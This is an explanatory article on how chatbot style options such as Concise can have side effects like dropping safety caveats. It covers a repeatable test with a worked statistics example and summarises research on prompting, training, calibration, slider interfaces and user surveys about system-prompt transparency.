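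Most of the studies also relied on people's own reports of trust or satisfaction. A person can rate a chatbot as untrustworthy and still follow its advice because checking takes too long. To find out whether people's trust matches a chatbot's accuracy, researchers need to observe which answers people act on and whether those answers are right.

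## How can the effect of an option be tested and made more predictable?

Anyone can test an option by asking a chatbot the same question many times under each setting and counting what the answers contain. One answer per setting isn't enough because answers vary even when the question and setting stay the same. If the test reveals a side effect, the user can try a more specific request, and the developer can retrain the model or redesign the control.

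### A test anyone can run

1. Pick a question where a missing detail would matter, and fix its exact wording.
2. Turn memory off and clear any custom instructions, because both can change the answers.
3. Ask the question three or four times under each setting. Make a checklist of every fact, caveat, piece of advice and example in the answers.
4. Ask the question at least ten more times under each setting, in a new chat each time. Alternate between the settings, so that a model update partway through affects both.
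5. Mark which checklist items each new answer contains. If possible, have someone else shuffle the answers first and hide which setting produced each one.
6. For each item, compare how often it appears under the two settings.

A tester should write the checklist from one set of answers and do the counts on another. Any two batches will differ somewhere, so a tester who picks the biggest difference and then tests it on the same answers will often mistake chance for an effect.

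A second batch of Default answers shows how much the results vary by chance. Suppose a caveat appears in nine of the first ten Default answers but only six of the next ten. Finding it in five of ten Concise answers would then be weak evidence that Concise removes it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. The item they care about most is the caveat that people with kidney disease should talk to a doctor first. These are invented results:

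| | Default | Concise |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat present | 9 | 4 |
| Caveat missing | 1 | 6 |

A difference this large could still be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the setting makes no difference. Free online calculators can run the test.

Thirteen of the 20 answers contain the caveat, and there are 77,520 ways to choose 13 answers from 20. If the setting makes no difference, all of these are equally likely. In 2,220 of them, nine or ten of the answers with the caveat are Default answers, and another 2,220 are just as uneven in the other direction. The probability of a split at least this uneven, known as the p-value, is therefore 4,440 ÷ 77,520, or about 0.057.

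Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is suggestive but not statistically significant. A single answer could also change that conclusion. If the caveat had appeared in three Concise answers instead of four, the p-value would have been about 0.02. The best solution is to collect more answers. The same proportions with 20 answers per setting (18 and 8) would give a p-value of about 0.002.

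Chance alone could easily make one item on a long checklist look significant, for example with 20 items and a threshold of 0.05. The user should choose the one or two most important items in advance and repeat the test for any others that look suspicious.

A small test can also miss a real effect. If Concise lowered the caveat's true frequency from 90% to 70%, ten answers per setting would usually fail to show the drop. The result also applies only to the question and model version tested, so it helps to try several questions and test again after an update.

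Researchers who run larger tests often have a language model compare the answers, but the order of the answers can affect its judgment. When Labroo and colleagues had a model rank several texts at once, it too often ranked the first one lowest, so they switched to comparing two texts at a time, in both orders. Cho and colleagues collected five replies for each style and conversation but only one neutral reply, so their comparisons don't show how much two neutral replies would have differed.

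### Better prompts and more attempts

The easiest way to remedy a side effect is to improve the instruction. Chang and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in their rewriting experiment. In some they suggested particular edits, such as combining short sentences or using fewer contractions, and in another they had the model propose its edits before making them.

More detailed prompts mainly helped the model change the text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the researchers added suggested edits and dropped the instruction to change nothing else. Side effects remained large under every prompt, though some prompts reduced them a little.

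The researchers also had the model make several attempts and kept the one closest to the target. With four attempts, this small model had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. So the model could produce better rewrites but rarely did on the first attempt. The method soon takes much more computation for small gains, because each doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

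It also requires a way to recognize the best attempt. Chang and colleagues had formulas for reading difficulty and formality. A chatbot company that wanted the friendliest answer with no missing warnings would first need a reliable way to detect when one was missing.

### Training a model to avoid side effects

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the same model on 3,072 requests, each to change either the reading difficulty or the formality of a text. The table shows average results for 1,024 requests about texts the model had not seen in training. Lower is better in every column.

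| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality (side effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to reduce miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to reduce side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training to reduce steering error cut it by 60%, but almost all of the improvement came from better calibration. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table lists that figure for the best of 128 attempts.) The original model's lower score was misleadingly good because the model had returned some texts unchanged, which the trained model stopped doing.

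The version in the last row isolated one property too strictly. It had almost no side effects, but its miscalibration was worse than 1, the score for returning every text unchanged. An option built this way would leave the rest of the answer alone but fail to make the change the user selected.

Before training, requests to change both difficulty and formality caused more side effects when the two had to move in opposite directions than when they had to move together. The paper reports as progress that this gap almost disappeared after training, but it closed mainly because the easier, same-direction requests got worse. Their orthogonality score, which is higher when there are more side effects, rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite directions fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

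The trained model did learn a useful technique, which was to shorten sentences. When it rewrote the casual Reddit post that the original model had made harder to read, it still used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. It also sometimes added details, which the formulas didn't penalize.

Editing a model's internal activity is an alternative to training. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, report that this produced the requested styles in over a dozen models while preserving their core capabilities. However, a model that keeps these capabilities can still leave a warning out of a particular answer.

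### Asking for the missing quality

Users can ask for the quality that an option tends to remove, along with the option itself. Cho and colleagues tried this with five pairs of qualities. When they asked for replies that were both concise and expert, the replies were no more concise than neutral ones. For three other pairs, the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the replies won against neutral ones.

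| First quality + second quality | First: asked for alone → with second | Second: not asked for → asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient + helpful | 53% → 39% | 29% → 95% |
| Curious + empathetic | 82% → 93% | 44% → 88% |
| Engaging + impartial | 98% → 99% | 30% → 48% |

According to the paper's abstract, such fixes often weaken the style the user wanted. With prompting, this happened in only two of the five pairs, concise with expert and efficient with helpful. In both pairs, the first quality requires a short reply, while the second probably takes extra words. Asking for both qualities is worth trying when they don't require replies of different lengths.

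A narrower request, such as "Be concise, but always mention drug interactions", might work better still because it adds one sentence, while "be concise and expert" could affect the whole answer. Cho and colleagues didn't test requests like this, but a user can include one as a third setting in the ten-answer test.

### What an interface can do

Designers can also make an option more predictable without changing the model's abilities. The main remedies help at different moments:

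| Remedy | When it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated levels | When the user moves between levels | Other properties can still change |
| Previews | Before the user chooses | The next answer may differ from the sample |
| Highlighted differences | After the answer appears | The user needs a second version to compare |
| Plain statement of what may change | Before the user chooses | A particular answer may not follow the usual pattern |

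### Calibrated levels

Calibration means measuring what each level of an option does and adjusting the option until each level has the effect its label describes. *CoBRA*, a system by Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), calibrates cognitive biases in the simulated people that social scientists use in experiments. For example, a researcher might want a simulated person to have a moderate tendency to trust authority, set at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA gives the model simulating that person questions adapted from classic psychology experiments, scores its answers, and adjusts the model until the score is close to the target.

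Liu and colleagues also described the levels in words, from "no authority bias" to "extreme authority bias". The results were uneven and hard to predict. The gap between the strongest and weakest bias averaged less than 0.26 points on the four-point scale, so changing the wording barely changed the behavior.

Putting numbers in the prompt, such as "level 35% out of 100%", widened the average range to 2.57 points but caused sudden jumps. Adjusting the model's internal activity gave smoother steps over a somewhat narrower range. No method was reliable on every task. On a card puzzle that measures confirmation bias, the average correlation between the requested and actual order of the levels was at most 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

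The same approach could help with a chatbot's reading levels. Suppose a developer wants four levels at school grades 6, 8, 10 and 12, and testing shows that an internal control produces text at those grades when set to strengths of 0, 50, 55 and 90. If the menu uses those four strengths, each step up raises the text by two grades, even though the strengths are unevenly spaced.

This is only an analogy, because *CoBRA* does not control tone, length or audience level. Even if a developer calibrated reading difficulty, answers at a lower level could still leave out facts. The developer would have to measure omissions separately, and check the levels again for different kinds of question and each new model.

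### Previews and highlighted differences

*DimSteer*, by Mallavarapu and Gu, turns differences between a model's own drafts into sliders. It offers up to three per prompt, and a second model names each slider by comparing drafts from its opposite ends.

Each slider has sample text from both ends, so writers can preview its effect. They can also reset a slider or create their own. The previews matter because the automatic names can be vague. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance, and few people could predict how the first two differ.

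The 16 participants mostly agreed that the labels described the changes accurately, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described, with a median of 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral score of 4. So a label can describe a control's main effect accurately but leave out other effects, even when the control is derived from the model's own variation.

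Thirteen participants used the highlighted differences while working with the sliders, and nine kept them on throughout. This suggests that people want to check what a control has done. It doesn't show that highlighting helps them catch side effects, because the study's ordinary prompting interface had it too. The tasks also involved short descriptions and workplace messages, which contained few facts or warnings to lose.

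Highlighting would be harder to add to a chatbot, which would have to write a second answer under Default for comparison. That would take extra time and computing, and some of the highlighted differences would come from random sampling rather than the option. The sliders also apply only to the current prompt, and a slider with the same name may act differently on the next prompt, so they are better suited to revising one draft than to setting a tone for every chat.

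### How much do users want to know and control?

A company could also tell users what an option does by publishing its instructions or describing its effects. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) asked 109 people about system prompts. They found that 89% wanted some transparency, including 21% who wanted it only in certain situations, and 79% wanted some control.

Far fewer (8%) wanted the complete control of unrestricted editing, while 20% wanted to set preferences without writing a prompt from scratch and 15% wanted to choose from preset options. One person wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI".

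Opinions also differed on what companies should disclose. Overall, 27% preferred the full prompt and 23% a summary. The full prompt was the most popular choice for a settings page, and a summary was the most popular for the start of a new chat. This supports showing a short description first and letting interested users open the details.

Publishing full system prompts can overload people. The nine official Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. Most users would not read that much text to find out what the Friendly option does. Many participants also saw risks in publishing system prompts, and 73% accepted security as a valid argument against it.

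The survey measured what people said they wanted, not what they would use. Participants learned about system prompts and considered the risks before answering questions about transparency, which may have increased demand for it. The survey was also about the system prompt as a whole, which covers much more than a style option.

Even a published prompt may not reveal an option's effects, because models don't always follow their instructions. A plain statement based on tests would be more useful. For example, a company could tell users that its Concise option usually halves the length of answers, often leaves out examples, and kept 96% of safety warnings in testing. It could get such figures by running the repeated-answer test on thousands of questions. Neumann and colleagues suggest short guides to a prompt's priorities, but they did not test whether these help people predict answers.

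### When to write a request instead

A written request can be more specific than any menu because it can include the exact caveat to keep, the reader's background and the facts that matter. In Mallavarapu and Gu's study, one participant who preferred ordinary prompting to sliders valued "the freedom to explain what exactly I want".

Typing requests took more time and effort than using sliders. Participants averaged 5.7 minutes per task when typing and 3.2 minutes with the sliders. They rated the effort at a median of 6 out of 7 for typing and 2 for sliders, although they felt equally successful with both. Several wanted to combine the two, using sliders for quick changes in style and written requests for everything else.

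Chatbot users can already do something similar by choosing a preset option and adding a sentence about what must stay in the answer. If the sentence works in repeated tests, they can save it as a custom instruction.
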